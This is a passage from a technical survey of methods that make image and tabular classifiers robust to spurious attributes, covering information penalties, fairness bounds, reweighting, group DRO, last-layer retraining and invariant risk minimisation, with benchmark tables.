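where β is the weight of the penalty. The mutual information equals H(A) − H(A|Z), and H(A) doesn't depend on the network, so the penalty amounts to raising H(A|Z), the uncertainty about the attribute for someone who sees only Z. Calculating H(A|Z) would require the exact probability of each attribute value given Z. Kim and colleagues approximate that probability with a third network, h, which learns to predict the attribute from Z. Training combines three updates:

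1. f and g change so that g predicts the label better.
2. h changes so that it predicts the attribute better from the current Z.
3. f changes so that h becomes less accurate and less certain.

The third update uses gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the gradient from h's loss before it reaches f. Early in training, f and g learn to classify by the attribute. Then h learns to detect the attribute in Z, and f learns to leave it out. In a successful run, h ends up guessing because Z contains no information about the attribute, not because h is too weak to detect it.

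On the ten-colour MNIST, the method was about as accurate as a network that Kim and colleagues trained and tested on grey digits. When they trained networks on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats and tested them on dark dogs and bright cats, accuracy was 75.0% with ordinary training and 90.3% with the method. The improvement was smaller for networks trained to recognise sex from pictures of young women's and older men's faces. On older women and young men, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 68.0%. Kim and colleagues suspect that age and sex affect some of the same facial features, so removing one also removes part of the other.

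### Other ways to estimate the information

Later methods differ mainly in how they estimate mutual information. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) introduces BackMI, which replaces the attribute predictor with a neural estimator that compares real and shuffled pairs of Z and A. The estimator must keep training because Z keeps changing. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) introduces CSAD, which learns one representation for the label and another for the attribute, and minimises the information they share. It also pairs representations from different images with similar attribute values to detect dependence that pairs from a single image would miss.

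*Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses the same kind of neural estimator to separate "causal" from "biased" features of patients. Its shuffled pairs combine patients with different labels, so the two halves of a pair aren't independent, and the result isn't strictly an estimate of mutual information. *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (2026) doesn't estimate mutual information and only requires the two sets of features to have no linear correlation. This takes little compute but is a much weaker condition than independence. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no linear correlation with its square, yet it determines the square.

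*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) searches for a less biased subnetwork inside an existing network, again using an auxiliary attribute classifier. It argues that limiting what this classifier can detect also limits the attribute information in the label predictions. This holds only while the classifier detects the attribute well, so the method updates the classifier periodically.

### Two limits on removal

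All these methods face a limit that Li and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper on removing bias. For any representation,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A)

The proof takes one line:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A)

The first step holds because Z contains at least as much information about the label and attribute together as about the label alone. The second is the chain rule. The third holds because Z can't remove more uncertainty about the label than remains once the attribute is known.

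In the two-by-two model at λ = 0.95, H(Y|A) is 0.286 bits. A representation with no attribute information can therefore contain at most 0.286 of the label's 1 bit of information, but the true maximum is 0.1 bits. A representation could reveal the label of every minority example, but to stay independent of the attribute, it would have to represent these examples the same way as an equal number of majority examples of the same class. Together, the two groups make up 10% of the data. The other 90% would have to look identical, so a predictor could only guess their labels, and its overall accuracy would be 55%.

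Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that gives this accuracy directly. If a predictor's output is independent of a two-valued attribute, then

error when A = 0 + error when A = 1 ≥ |P(Y=1|A=0) − P(Y=1|A=1)|

For example, suppose 95% of the examples with one attribute value are positive, and 5% of those with the other value are. If a predictor labels a share p of each group positive, as independence requires, it must be wrong on at least |0.95 − p| of the first group and |0.05 − p| of the second. The two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so their average is at least 45%. The right side of the inequality is 2λ − 1 in the balanced model, 0.84 for the Waterbirds training set and 0.22 for CelebA.

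If the predictor classifies slightly different shares of the two sets as positive, the minimum total error falls by that difference. Zhao and Gordon tested this trade-off on Adult, a set of US census records, with an income of at least $50,000 as the label and sex as the attribute. The label applied to 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. A strong adversarial penalty reduced the difference between men's and women's positive prediction rates from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, but the sum of the two error rates rose from 27.5% to 36.0%.

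*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) instead discusses requiring equal error rates for both attribute values. A perfect predictor can meet this requirement even when the label is more common with one value than with the other.

### Why the correct answer contains attribute information

Both limits depend on the association between label and attribute in the data. If the two are independent in the test data, H(Y|A) equals H(Y) and the right side of Zhao and Gordon's inequality is zero, so neither limit restricts the predictor. The limits therefore don't imply that core features fail at test. In the two-by-two model's test data, the core feature predicts every label and contains no information about the attribute.

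In the training data, however, the same core feature has 0.714 bits of information about the attribute at λ = 0.95, because it equals the label, which is informative about the attribute. Any representation that determines the label has at least I(Y;A) bits of information about the attribute, which is 0.54 bits in Waterbirds. Requiring I(Z;A) = 0 on biased data therefore rules out the core feature. If β is above 1.4, the core feature in this example has a higher total loss than a representation that contains no information.

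The penalty can still help with a moderate weight, because it is larger for a representation that copies the attribute than for one that uses the core feature. A representation that copies the attribute has a full bit of attribute information, 0.286 bits more than the core feature has. This difference is H(A|Y), the uncertainty about the attribute once the label is known. It shrinks to 0.081 bits at λ = 0.99 and to zero at λ = 1, so the penalty should become less useful as the dependence grows.

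### How much dependence the methods tolerate

Earlier papers had tested these methods on Colored MNIST only at colour variances of 0.02 to 0.05. Li and colleagues extended the range down to zero, where all training images of a given digit have exactly the same colour, and trained each method 15 times at each variance. The colours of the test digits were random. A method's breaking point is the largest variance at which its accuracy was no longer significantly better than that of ordinary training, so a lower value is better.

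| Method | How it limits attribute information | Breaking point (colour variance) |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | Estimates information between two representations | 0.002 |
| BackMI | Neural estimator | 0.007 |
| Kim and colleagues | Attribute predictor | 0.009 |
| EnD | Pushes apart the features of images with the same attribute | 0.012 |

Every method broke down at some variance below the range that earlier papers had tested. At zero variance, all of them performed close to chance.

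For CelebA, Li and colleagues kept the 89,754 training images of blond women and non-blond men and varied the number of other images, so that H(Y|A) ranged from 0 to 0.52 bits, its value for the full training set. (The paper gives its values in nats.) For Adult, they kept the training set at 7,076 records and varied the group proportions, so that H(Y|A) ranged from 0 to 1 bit. On both datasets, the methods became less accurate as the dependence grew, and eventually did no better than ordinary training.

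The table shows the results at H(Y|A) = 0, where no training example breaks the pairing of label and attribute. Half of each balanced test set consists of examples that do break it, such as blond men.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy on balanced test set | Accuracy on examples that break the pairing | I(Z;A) in training (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0.82 |
| CelebA, six methods | 63.2–66.8% | 29.1–33.9% | 0.79–0.82 |
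| Adult, ordinary | 50.6% | 1.2% | 1.00 |
| Adult, six methods | 50.1–50.8% | 0.4–1.4% | 1.00 |

CSAD, which had the best breaking point on MNIST, had the lowest balanced accuracy on CelebA. None of the six methods removed much attribute information. Li and colleagues explain this with their bound, which implies that a network can't remove the attribute and still predict the label when one determines the other. They suggest that the methods favour accuracy over removing the attribute because the label loss has a larger weight.

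The bound explains why the attribute information stayed in the representation, but not why test accuracy was low. The label has 0.82 bits of entropy in this version of CelebA, so a representation with 0.79 bits about the attribute could still contain nearly everything about the label. The lack of counterexamples explains the low accuracy better. Li and colleagues also estimated each term of the bound on CelebA and found that the inequality held for every method, but this is mainly a check on the estimator because the inequality is a theorem.

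In Kim and colleagues' dataset of bright dogs and dark cats, H(Y|A) was also 0, yet their method improved accuracy by 15 points. One likely reason is that their network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet. The attribute they penalised was also more detailed than "bright" or "dark". They used a small version of the image with its colours reduced to eight levels, which still varied within each class.

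### Independence within each class

In *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) propose penalising I(Z;A|Y), the information Z contains about the attribute once the label is known. They assume that the label depends only on a core signal and that the attribute is associated with this signal in training but not at test. For a linear version of this model, they prove that the best classifier is independent of the attribute within each class but not overall, like the core-only rule in the Gaussian example.

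The table compares the two penalties in the two-by-two model at λ = 0.95.

| Contents of Z | Lowest label loss (bits) | I(Z;A) (bits) | I(Z;A\|Y) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0 | 0.714 | 0 |
| Attribute | 0.286 | 1 | 0.286 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0.286 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the conditional penalty, the core feature has the lowest total loss at any positive weight. But at λ = 1, the conditional penalty is zero for every representation, because it cannot exceed H(A|Y), which is zero when the label determines the attribute. The first three rows are then identical, with no label loss, 1 bit of attribute information and a conditional penalty of zero.

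Reimers and colleagues compared the two penalties on photographs from the cats-and-dogs collection that Kim and colleagues used. They measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which checks whether examples with similar representations also tend to have similar attributes. Each training set had fewer than 2,500 images, and the networks started from random weights. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on a test set without the association.

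| Agreement between light fur and "dog" | Ordinary training | Overall penalty | Penalty within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.6 | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.8 | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 0.9 | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |

The overall penalty did more harm as the dependence grew, up to an agreement of 0.9, as expected if it penalises the correct answer. The conditional penalty avoided most of this harm but beat ordinary training by at most 1.6 points in these rows. Neither penalty helped at perfect agreement. When Reimers and colleagues reversed the pairing, so that most dogs were dark, the conditional penalty again did better than the overall one at every biased setting, and it beat ordinary training by at most 1.8 points.

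Their synthetic experiment seems to contradict the claim that the conditional penalty has no effect at λ = 1. Models learned to recognise shapes from 600 tiny images in which every cross was green and every square was violet. On test images whose colours were unrelated to shape, ordinary training reached 81.9% accuracy, four published methods based on overall dependence reached 73.6% to 77.1%, and three versions of the conditional penalty reached 84.0% to 85.4%. When both penalties used mutual information and differed only in the type of independence, accuracy was 58.3% with the overall penalty and 84.0% with the conditional one.

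The longer preprint, *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021), contains the likely explanation. The researchers added random noise to the colour of every pixel and used the resulting average colour as the attribute. Some crosses were therefore slightly greener than others, and H(A|Y) was above zero. A network that responds to shades of green probably also responds to the difference between green and violet, so penalising its response to shades can also weaken its response to that difference. If the attribute had been a plain green-or-violet label, the conditional penalty would have had no effect.

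The conditional penalty is also wrong for some problems. Reimers and colleagues mention a system that predicts absence from work and is supposed to ignore pregnancy. Their assumptions fail in this case because sex affects absence even where the system is in use. A perfectly accurate prediction would therefore include the effect that the designers want to exclude.

### Removing information and ignoring it

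Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, derived the same conditional measure from a causal diagram. The representation can be associated with the attribute because the network detects the attribute in the image, or merely because the network predicts the label, which shares a common cause with the attribute. Conditioning on the label blocks the second path.

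Estimating I(Z;A|Y) as a difference between two neural estimates would make training unstable, so Seo and colleagues use the identity

I(Z,Y;A) = I(Z;A|Y) + I(Y;A)

The last term depends only on the data. Minimising the left side, which takes a single estimator, therefore minimises the conditional measure as well.

They tested the penalty with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. All models used resampling to balance the classes. The information values below are converted from nats.

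| Dataset | Training | I(Z;A\|Y) (bits) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 0.63 | 53.2% |
| | Ordinary with penalty | 0.16 | 67.4% |
| | Group DRO | 0.59 | 77.6% |
| | Group DRO with penalty | 0.06 | 85.4% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 0.70 | 52.3% |
| | Ordinary with penalty | 0.15 | 72.2% |
| | Group DRO | 0.54 | 72.4% |
| | Group DRO with penalty | 0.14 | 76.9% |

The penalty helped in all four comparisons. But on CelebA, Group DRO without the penalty did better than ordinary training with it, while keeping almost as much attribute information as ordinary training alone. Evidently, a network can represent the attribute but give it little weight in its predictions. Seo and colleagues also refit only the final layer on class-balanced data, which left the representation unchanged but raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 19 points. They take this as a sign that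 accuracy is a poor measure of bias in the features. It also shows that a large gain in worst-group accuracy doesn't require removing the attribute from the features.

Removing more attribute information didn't always improve worst-group accuracy. When Seo and colleagues doubled the penalty weight from 5 to 10, I(Z;A|Y) on CelebA fell from 0.16 to 0.07 bits, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 67.4% to 65.6%.

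Removing attribute information may help more when the test data also differ from the training data in other ways. In one experiment, the researchers trained on older faces and tested on younger ones. Worst-group accuracy was 43.5% with ordinary training, 68.1% with Group DRO and 79.7% with ordinary training plus the penalty. But when they trained on slim faces and tested on chubby ones, Group DRO (67.6%) did better than ordinary training plus the penalty (54.2%).

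A model can still depend on the attribute even when its predictions are independent of it within each class. Veitch and colleagues define counterfactual invariance as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when only the attribute changes. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that this requirement implies conditional independence when the causal structure is suitable, but that conditional independence places no limit on how badly a model can violate the requirement. For example, suppose a model's prediction is the product of an attribute of ±1 and some random ±1 detail of the image. The prediction is independent of the attribute, both overall and within classes, but changing the attribute always reverses it.

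### Filtering the attribute out of the input

When label and attribute always occur together, the evidence to separate them has to come from outside the training set. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) formalises this requirement as a "Universal distribution", a second source of inputs in which the attribute does not determine the label. Its method needs examples from this source with attribute labels but not class labels. For a hair-colour classifier, these could be face photographs labelled only by sex. Attribute labels take less work to collect because one set can serve many tasks.

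The method trains a filter that takes an image and returns an altered image without the attribute. An encoder compresses the image, and a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed version and a separately supplied attribute value. Supplying the true value should reproduce the original. Supplying the same neutral value for every image, such as one fixed colour for all digits, produces the filtered version. Training the filter combines four losses:

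- an estimate of the mutual information between the compressed image and the attribute;
- the error of an attribute predictor, which checks that each output has the supplied attribute value;
- the difference between the original and its reconstruction;
- the score of a critic network that tries to tell filtered images from originals.

An ordinary classifier then learns from filtered versions of the biased training set.

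The table shows the effect of the extra data at H(Y|A) = 0. For CelebA, the extra data came from FFHQ, another collection of face photographs. For Adult, it was the balanced training set without the income labels.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy on balanced test set | Accuracy on examples that break the pairing | I(Z;A) in training (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, filter without extra data | 66.3% | 32.2% | 0.79 |
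| CelebA, filter with extra data | 71.5% | 47.2% | 0.68 |
| Adult, filter without extra data | 50.1% | 0.6% | 1.00 |
| Adult, filter with extra data | 74.9% | 57.6% | 0.65 |

Without extra data, the filter was no better than ordinary training. Adding it still left accuracy slightly below chance on CelebA examples that break the pairing. Computer-generated faces worked about as well as FFHQ as the extra data. Even a perfect filter would leave attribute information in the biased training set, because the label reveals the attribute there. A filter should therefore be judged on data where the label and the attribute vary separately.

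The comparison with the other methods isn't quite fair, because they can't use examples without class labels. Li and colleagues therefore used a classifier trained on the biased data to predict the missing labels, and gave every method the enlarged dataset. The six other methods then reached 67.5% to 70.6% on the balanced CelebA test, and the filter 72.1%. On Adult, the others reached 68.5% to 73.8%, and the filter 76.4%. Much of the improvement on Adult therefore came from the additional records. All of these records break the pairing of sex and income, and selecting them requires the true incomes, so the Adult test was easier than a real application would be.

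The filter also removes only some of the information about a person's sex. In a test with the full CelebA training set, a new classifier could still recognise sex from filtered images 84.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% from the originals. Dropping the reconstruction loss reduced accuracy on sex to 70.9%, but it also reduced average accuracy on 23 other facial attributes from 81.6% to 43.8%.

The filter also requires extra data that isn't too biased. As Li and colleagues strengthened the association between colour and digit in the extra MNIST images, the filter gradually lost its advantage over ordinary training.

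## Breaking the dependence by rebalancing, retraining or adding data

A filter for the attribute needs data in which the attribute and the label vary separately. If the training set already contains some counterexamples, it is simpler to give them more weight until the attribute no longer predicts the label. The network can still represent the attribute, but using it helps much less.

### Independence weights and their cost

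Each example gets the weight

w(y,a) = P(y)P(a) / P(y,a)

Weighting each group by P(y)P(a)/P(y,a) makes its share of the data P(y)P(a). The label and attribute are then independent, and the proportions of the classes and of the attribute values stay the same. Makar and colleagues used such weights to obtain their unconfounded distribution.

In the two-by-two model at λ = 0.95, each majority group makes up 47.5% of the data and each minority group 2.5%. If the label and the spurious attribute were independent, each group would make up 25%, so each majority example gets a weight of 0.25/0.475 ≈ 0.53 and each minority example a weight of 0.25/0.025 = 10.

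Large weights on a few examples make any average over the data less precise. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, (Σw)²/Σw², if the groups are equally variable. The weights here are 1/(2λ) and 1/(2(1−λ)), and they add up to n, so

Σw² = n [λ/(4λ²) + (1−λ)/(4(1−λ)²)] = n / (4λ(1−λ))

effective sample size = n² / Σw² = 4λ(1−λ)n

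At λ = 0.95 this is 19% of the data, so a thousand weighted examples are worth 190 balanced ones.

The expression 4λ(1−λ) is also the slowdown factor. The two match because, once a network has learned the attribute, its gradient weights on the two groups are in the same ratio as the independence weights. The gradient weights then balance the examples too, but the total gradient is much smaller. Independence weights restore the size of the core gradient from the start of training, but not its precision.

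The table gives the effective sample size for three ways of balancing, calculated from the group counts.

| Way of balancing | Two-by-two model, λ = 0.95 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence weights | 19% | 1,190 (25%) | 118,200 (73%) |
| Equal total weight for every group | 19% | 650 (14%) | 20,200 (12%) |
| Undersampling to the smallest group | 10% | 224 (5%) | 5,548 (3%) |

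Independence weights cause little loss in CelebA because the label and the spurious attribute are only weakly dependent there. Giving every group the same total weight also balances the classes, and this balancing causes most of the loss in CelebA.

Undersampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In the two-by-two model it keeps 2(1−λ)n examples, about half the effective sample size of weighting when λ is high. However, it still works in models large enough to fit every example, where weights lose their effect. Chatterji and colleagues' minimax bound implies that no method can do much better than undersampling when the groups overlap little.

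Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, treat all such methods as importance weighting. The expected loss on the test distribution equals the expected training loss with each example weighted by P_test(x,y)/P_train(x,y). This equality requires the same kind of overlap between groups as Makar and colleagues' guarantee. Group proportions alone give the right weights only when nothing but those proportions differs between training and test. At λ = 1, the formula for w divides by zero for the missing groups.

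### Optimising for the worst group

Independence weights depend only on how common a group is, and a rare group may be easy or hard to classify. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights to the losses. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the highest average loss of any group:

θ_DRO = argmin max_g (average loss on group g)

In the Gaussian example with unlimited data, the solution is the core-only rule. Training only on the currently worst group would be unstable, so their algorithm keeps a weight for every group and repeats three steps:

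1. Compute the average loss on each group.
2. Raise the weights of the groups with high losses relative to the others.
3. Update the network on the weighted sum of the group losses.

The method needs the group of every training example but doesn't use it at test time.

A network that fits all its training examples has almost no loss on any group, so the highest group loss is as uninformative as the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with either early stopping or a penalty on squared weights 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

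| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, usual penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy. A network that can't fit every training example will get some wrong, and under ERM these are the minority examples, because those errors add little to the average loss. With group DRO, average accuracy was at most a few points lower than with ERM. On MultiNLI, early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, but a stronger regularisation penalty did not help.

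Even then, models generalise less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower at test than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant to tune. For waterbirds on land this term is eight times as large as for landbirds on land, so training continues to favour the small group after the two losses are equal.

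### Retraining only the last layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a cheaper method in 2022, called deep feature reweighting. It assumes that ordinary training has already produced usable core features and that the final layer merely gives the attribute too much weight. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes the steps:

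1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Assemble a small dataset with equal numbers from every group, preferably from examples held out of the first step.
3. Freeze every layer except the last, and train that layer on the balanced data.

In the original experiments, the balanced set was a quarter the size of the training set, but the smallest group limits how large it can be. If a dataset has only a few counterexamples, the balanced set may be too small to represent any of the groups.

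In the string experiments of Qiu and colleagues, retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced its weights on the attribute's neurons relative to those on the core neurons. This fits the limit of the attribute's weight under their loss, ½ ln(λ/(1−λ)), which is zero on balanced data. The gain was largest early in training, when the network's signal from the core feature was still weak and the attribute often determined the prediction. Retraining the last layer on the biased training set also helped, provided a heavy penalty kept most of its weights at zero.

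Yang and colleagues tested the assumption on real data by using balanced training for one part of the network at a time. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balanced training of the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, while balanced training of the representation lowered it by 0.3, so the classifier seems to be the main problem on these datasets. On datasets where the main problem was a rare attribute value, balancing the classifier did not improve accuracy, but balancing the representation raised it by 1.1 points. Ordinary training may therefore not learn good enough features for rare kinds of input.

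### How the remedies compare

Yang and colleagues benchmarked these methods under one procedure. The results below are worst-group accuracies when neither the training nor the validation data had attribute labels, so methods that normally balance groups could only balance classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
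| Drawing all classes equally often | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO, applied to classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| Retraining the classifier on balanced classes | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

Deep feature reweighting has the highest average, but the reasons differ between datasets. On CelebA and CheXpert it did about as well as sampling the classes equally often, so class balance can explain the gain. On Waterbirds it beat equal class sampling by 19 points and the other method that retrains the classifier by almost 13.

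The data used for retraining probably explains this result. Deep feature reweighting usually takes that data from the validation set, and Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between land and water in the Waterbirds validation set, so balancing the classes there also balances the groups. The 89.0% is probably the result of retraining on unbiased data, which a practitioner with only biased data could not reproduce.

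Group DRO did much better with attribute labels in the training set, while methods that ignore groups did not improve. Attribute labels in the validation set mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Selecting models by their worst-class accuracy instead of their worst-group accuracy lowered accuracy by less than two points on average.

None of the methods solved the problem of attribute values that appear at test time but not in training. Weights can't supply these values because they only change how much the existing examples count. Three datasets in the benchmark have this problem, and balancing either the representation or the classifier lowered worst-group accuracy on them by 0.4 points on average. Some methods gained a few points on one of these datasets, but no method beat ERM on all three.

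The same limit applies when the training data contain both attribute values but lack some combinations of attribute and label. Liu and colleagues ran several methods on the two versions of Waterbirds, in which bird type and background agree in 95% and 100% of training examples.

| Method | Worst group, 95% agreement | Worst group, 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Higher weights for small groups | 89.3% | 56.4% |
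| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| ERM on images with the background removed | 85.6% | 83.0% |

At 100% agreement, the three methods that use group labels lose most of their advantage. Each class then has only one background, so the remaining advantage can't come from balancing backgrounds within a class.

SupER, Liu and colleagues' own method, gets its extra information from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Given the word "bird", CLIP highlights the parts of an image that it associates with birds. SupER trains one set of features to respond to those parts and another to respond to the rest, then classifies using only the first set. The word "bird" applies equally to waterbirds and landbirds, so it doesn't reveal the label, but it does provide the information that the label is about birds, which the network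 can't get from the biased dataset.

In the last row, a network that never sees a background reaches 85.6% on the standard version, yet several methods score higher with the backgrounds present. Liu and colleagues also warn that years of tuning may have overfitted these methods to the benchmark, so differences of a few points near 90% mean little.

### Guessing which examples are in the minority

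Group labels are expensive, and often nobody knows in advance which attribute to label. *Just Train Twice* is the best-known method that tries to do without group labels. It trains a first network briefly, takes that network's training errors to be the minority examples, and trains a second network with extra copies of them. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a biased network and a second network side by side, and the second gives more weight to examples on which the biased network has a high loss.

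If the first network copies the attribute, its errors are exactly the minority examples. As the network learns more of the core feature, its errors become a less reliable guide to which examples are in the minority. In the Gaussian example at λ = 0.95, the best predictor using both features misclassifies 68% of the minority and 0.7% of the majority. Minority examples make up 84% of its errors, but the other 32% of the minority is classified correctly and so goes undetected. A predictor that uses only the core feature misclassifies 15.9% of both groups. Minority examples then make up 5% of its errors, the same as their share of the data, so the errors don't help identify them.

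Qiu and colleagues measured how well such guesses match the true minority with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in at least one. The two predictors above would score 0.60 and 0.04. With parities, where the attribute was much simpler than the core feature, *Just Train Twice* and the similar method SPARE identified the minority well. With staircases, the network learned parts of both features at once, and the best score stayed below 0.5. The same happened with a set of paired images whose two halves were closer in difficulty. Training with extra copies of the guessed minority then did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that this weakness doesn't show up on the usual benchmarks because their attributes are unusually simple.

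These methods also depend on group labels more than their descriptions suggest. In the comparison table in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), *Just Train Twice* reaches a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA with group labels for the validation set and 40.6% without them. LfF's falls from 77.2% to 24.4%. The labels help to choose settings such as how long to train the first network, which determines whether its errors are informative. Yang and colleagues got similar results without labels, with *Just Train Twice* reaching 48.3% on CelebA, 9 points below ERM.

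Shen and Zhao made the task harder with a ten-colour MNIST in which only 2% or 0.5% of the examples break the link between digit and colour. They chose models by average validation accuracy, which disadvantages methods aimed at the worst group.

| Method | Colours known, 2% | Colours known, 0.5% | Colours unknown, 2% | Colours unknown, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.8% | 1.1% | 56.8% | 1.1% |
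| Balanced resampling | 92.0% | 66.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 56.8% | 2.0% | 48.9% | 2.0% |
| Shen and Zhao's weights | 92.3% | 84.6% | 81.0% | 58.0% |

The method lowers an example's weight according to the estimated probability that its attribute matches its label. When the colours are unknown, it estimates this probability by overfitting one network to the training set and another to the validation set. If both networks give an example a similar probability, the example is treated as following the usual pattern. A variant that used only the first network's confidence reached 3.4% at the harder setting, so most of the success came from comparing the two networks. The method did worse than ERM on the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy with known attributes was 43.3%, compared with 48.2% for ERM and 62.2% for balanced resampling.

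Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for the minority in the geometry of the features instead of in the errors. Their model of the data is the one in Puli and colleagues' margin argument, with an attribute of size B and a core feature of size 1. The average waterbird is then at (2λ−1)B along the attribute's direction and at 1 along the core direction, and the average landbird is at the opposite point. A waterbird on land is at −B and 1. Ignoring noise, it is closer to the average landbird when

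(2λ − 1)B² > 1

so a minority example reveals itself by lying nearer to the wrong class. At λ = 0.95 this requires B to be above 1.05, and at λ = 0.6 above 2.24. A weaker attribute leaves every example nearest to its own class, and the method finds nothing to correct. With noisy core features, some unusual majority examples would also cross over.

The next step averages the two parts of each class with equal weight to estimate where the class would be centred in balanced data. A simple rescaling of the features then moves the examples towards these centres, and the last layer is trained on the rescaled features. Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points in worst-group accuracy over ERM on image and text benchmarks, after a few minutes of extra training. Their condition on B still requires the attribute to be more prominent than the core feature, similar to the condition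 under which early errors are informative.

### Several training environments

Data from several sources can reveal an unstable attribute without any attribute labels. In the two-colour MNIST, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while the digit's relation to the label stays the same. Pooling the sets would hide this difference, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, keeps them separate and searches for a representation on which the same classifier is best for every set.

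*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much data this takes. In its model, the label depends on k core directions among d features, and the rest of the input may relate to the label differently in each environment. The diversity parameter γ measures how much this relationship varies between environments. To calculate it, the researchers hold the core features fixed, average each spurious feature within every environment, and take the largest difference between any two environments. They then combine these differences over all values of the core features.

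Suppose the environments differ only in how strongly the label affects the spurious features. If these effects are identical everywhere, no amount of data identifies the core directions. Otherwise, with E environments, the critical number of examples per environment is

n* = C₀ k(d−k) / (E γ²)

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the noise. With fewer than half this number, every method has a large error on some problem of this kind. With more than twice as many, a method exists whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, though it may be too slow to run.

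Halving the diversity thus quadruples the data needed. The correlations between colour and label in the two MNIST training sets are 0.6 and 0.8, a difference of 0.2. If colour matched the label 60% and 90% of the time, the difference would be 0.6. By the same scaling, a learner would need a ninth of the data.

The result requires the environments to differ along every spurious direction, because a spurious attribute that doesn't vary between them looks exactly like a core feature. The rank condition that guarantees this takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 for the 20 features and four core directions in Zhou and colleagues' main experiments. They used four, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 still had the expected effect, increasing the share of core features they identified from 20% to 100%. In another comparison, using ten times as many examples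 raised it from 70% to 100%.

Finding the core features may also take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues start with a search problem in which a small hidden set of features predicts the label through a single weighted sum. They assume that there is enough data to find this set by trying every possibility, but that no algorithm can find it in polynomial time. They then add one spurious feature, whose relation to the label differs between two environments. Any polynomial-time algorithm for finding the core direction would also solve the original search problem, which contradicts the assumption.

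This barrier depends on an assumption that the paper motivates but does not derive from better-known hard problems, and it concerns specially constructed cases. Fast methods can succeed if, for example, each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments, as it does for colour. On synthetic data designed to contain many misleading features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

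The experiments on standard benchmarks are weaker evidence for the role of diversity. On Waterbirds, going from low to high diversity raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 74% to 86%, but it also raised ERM's from 68% to 84%, even though ERM does not use the environments. The high-diversity setting also reduced the bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to zero, which would help any learner. On Coloured MNIST, IRM was 7 points ahead of ERM at zero diversity and 8 points ahead at high diversity, so its lead did not depend much on diversity.

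Zhou and colleagues suggest an easy check, which is to take the features an ordinary network has learned, compute each one's correlation with the label in every environment, and note the range. If the median range across features is small, data from a different kind of source will probably help more than additional data from the same sources.

### Generated counterexamples

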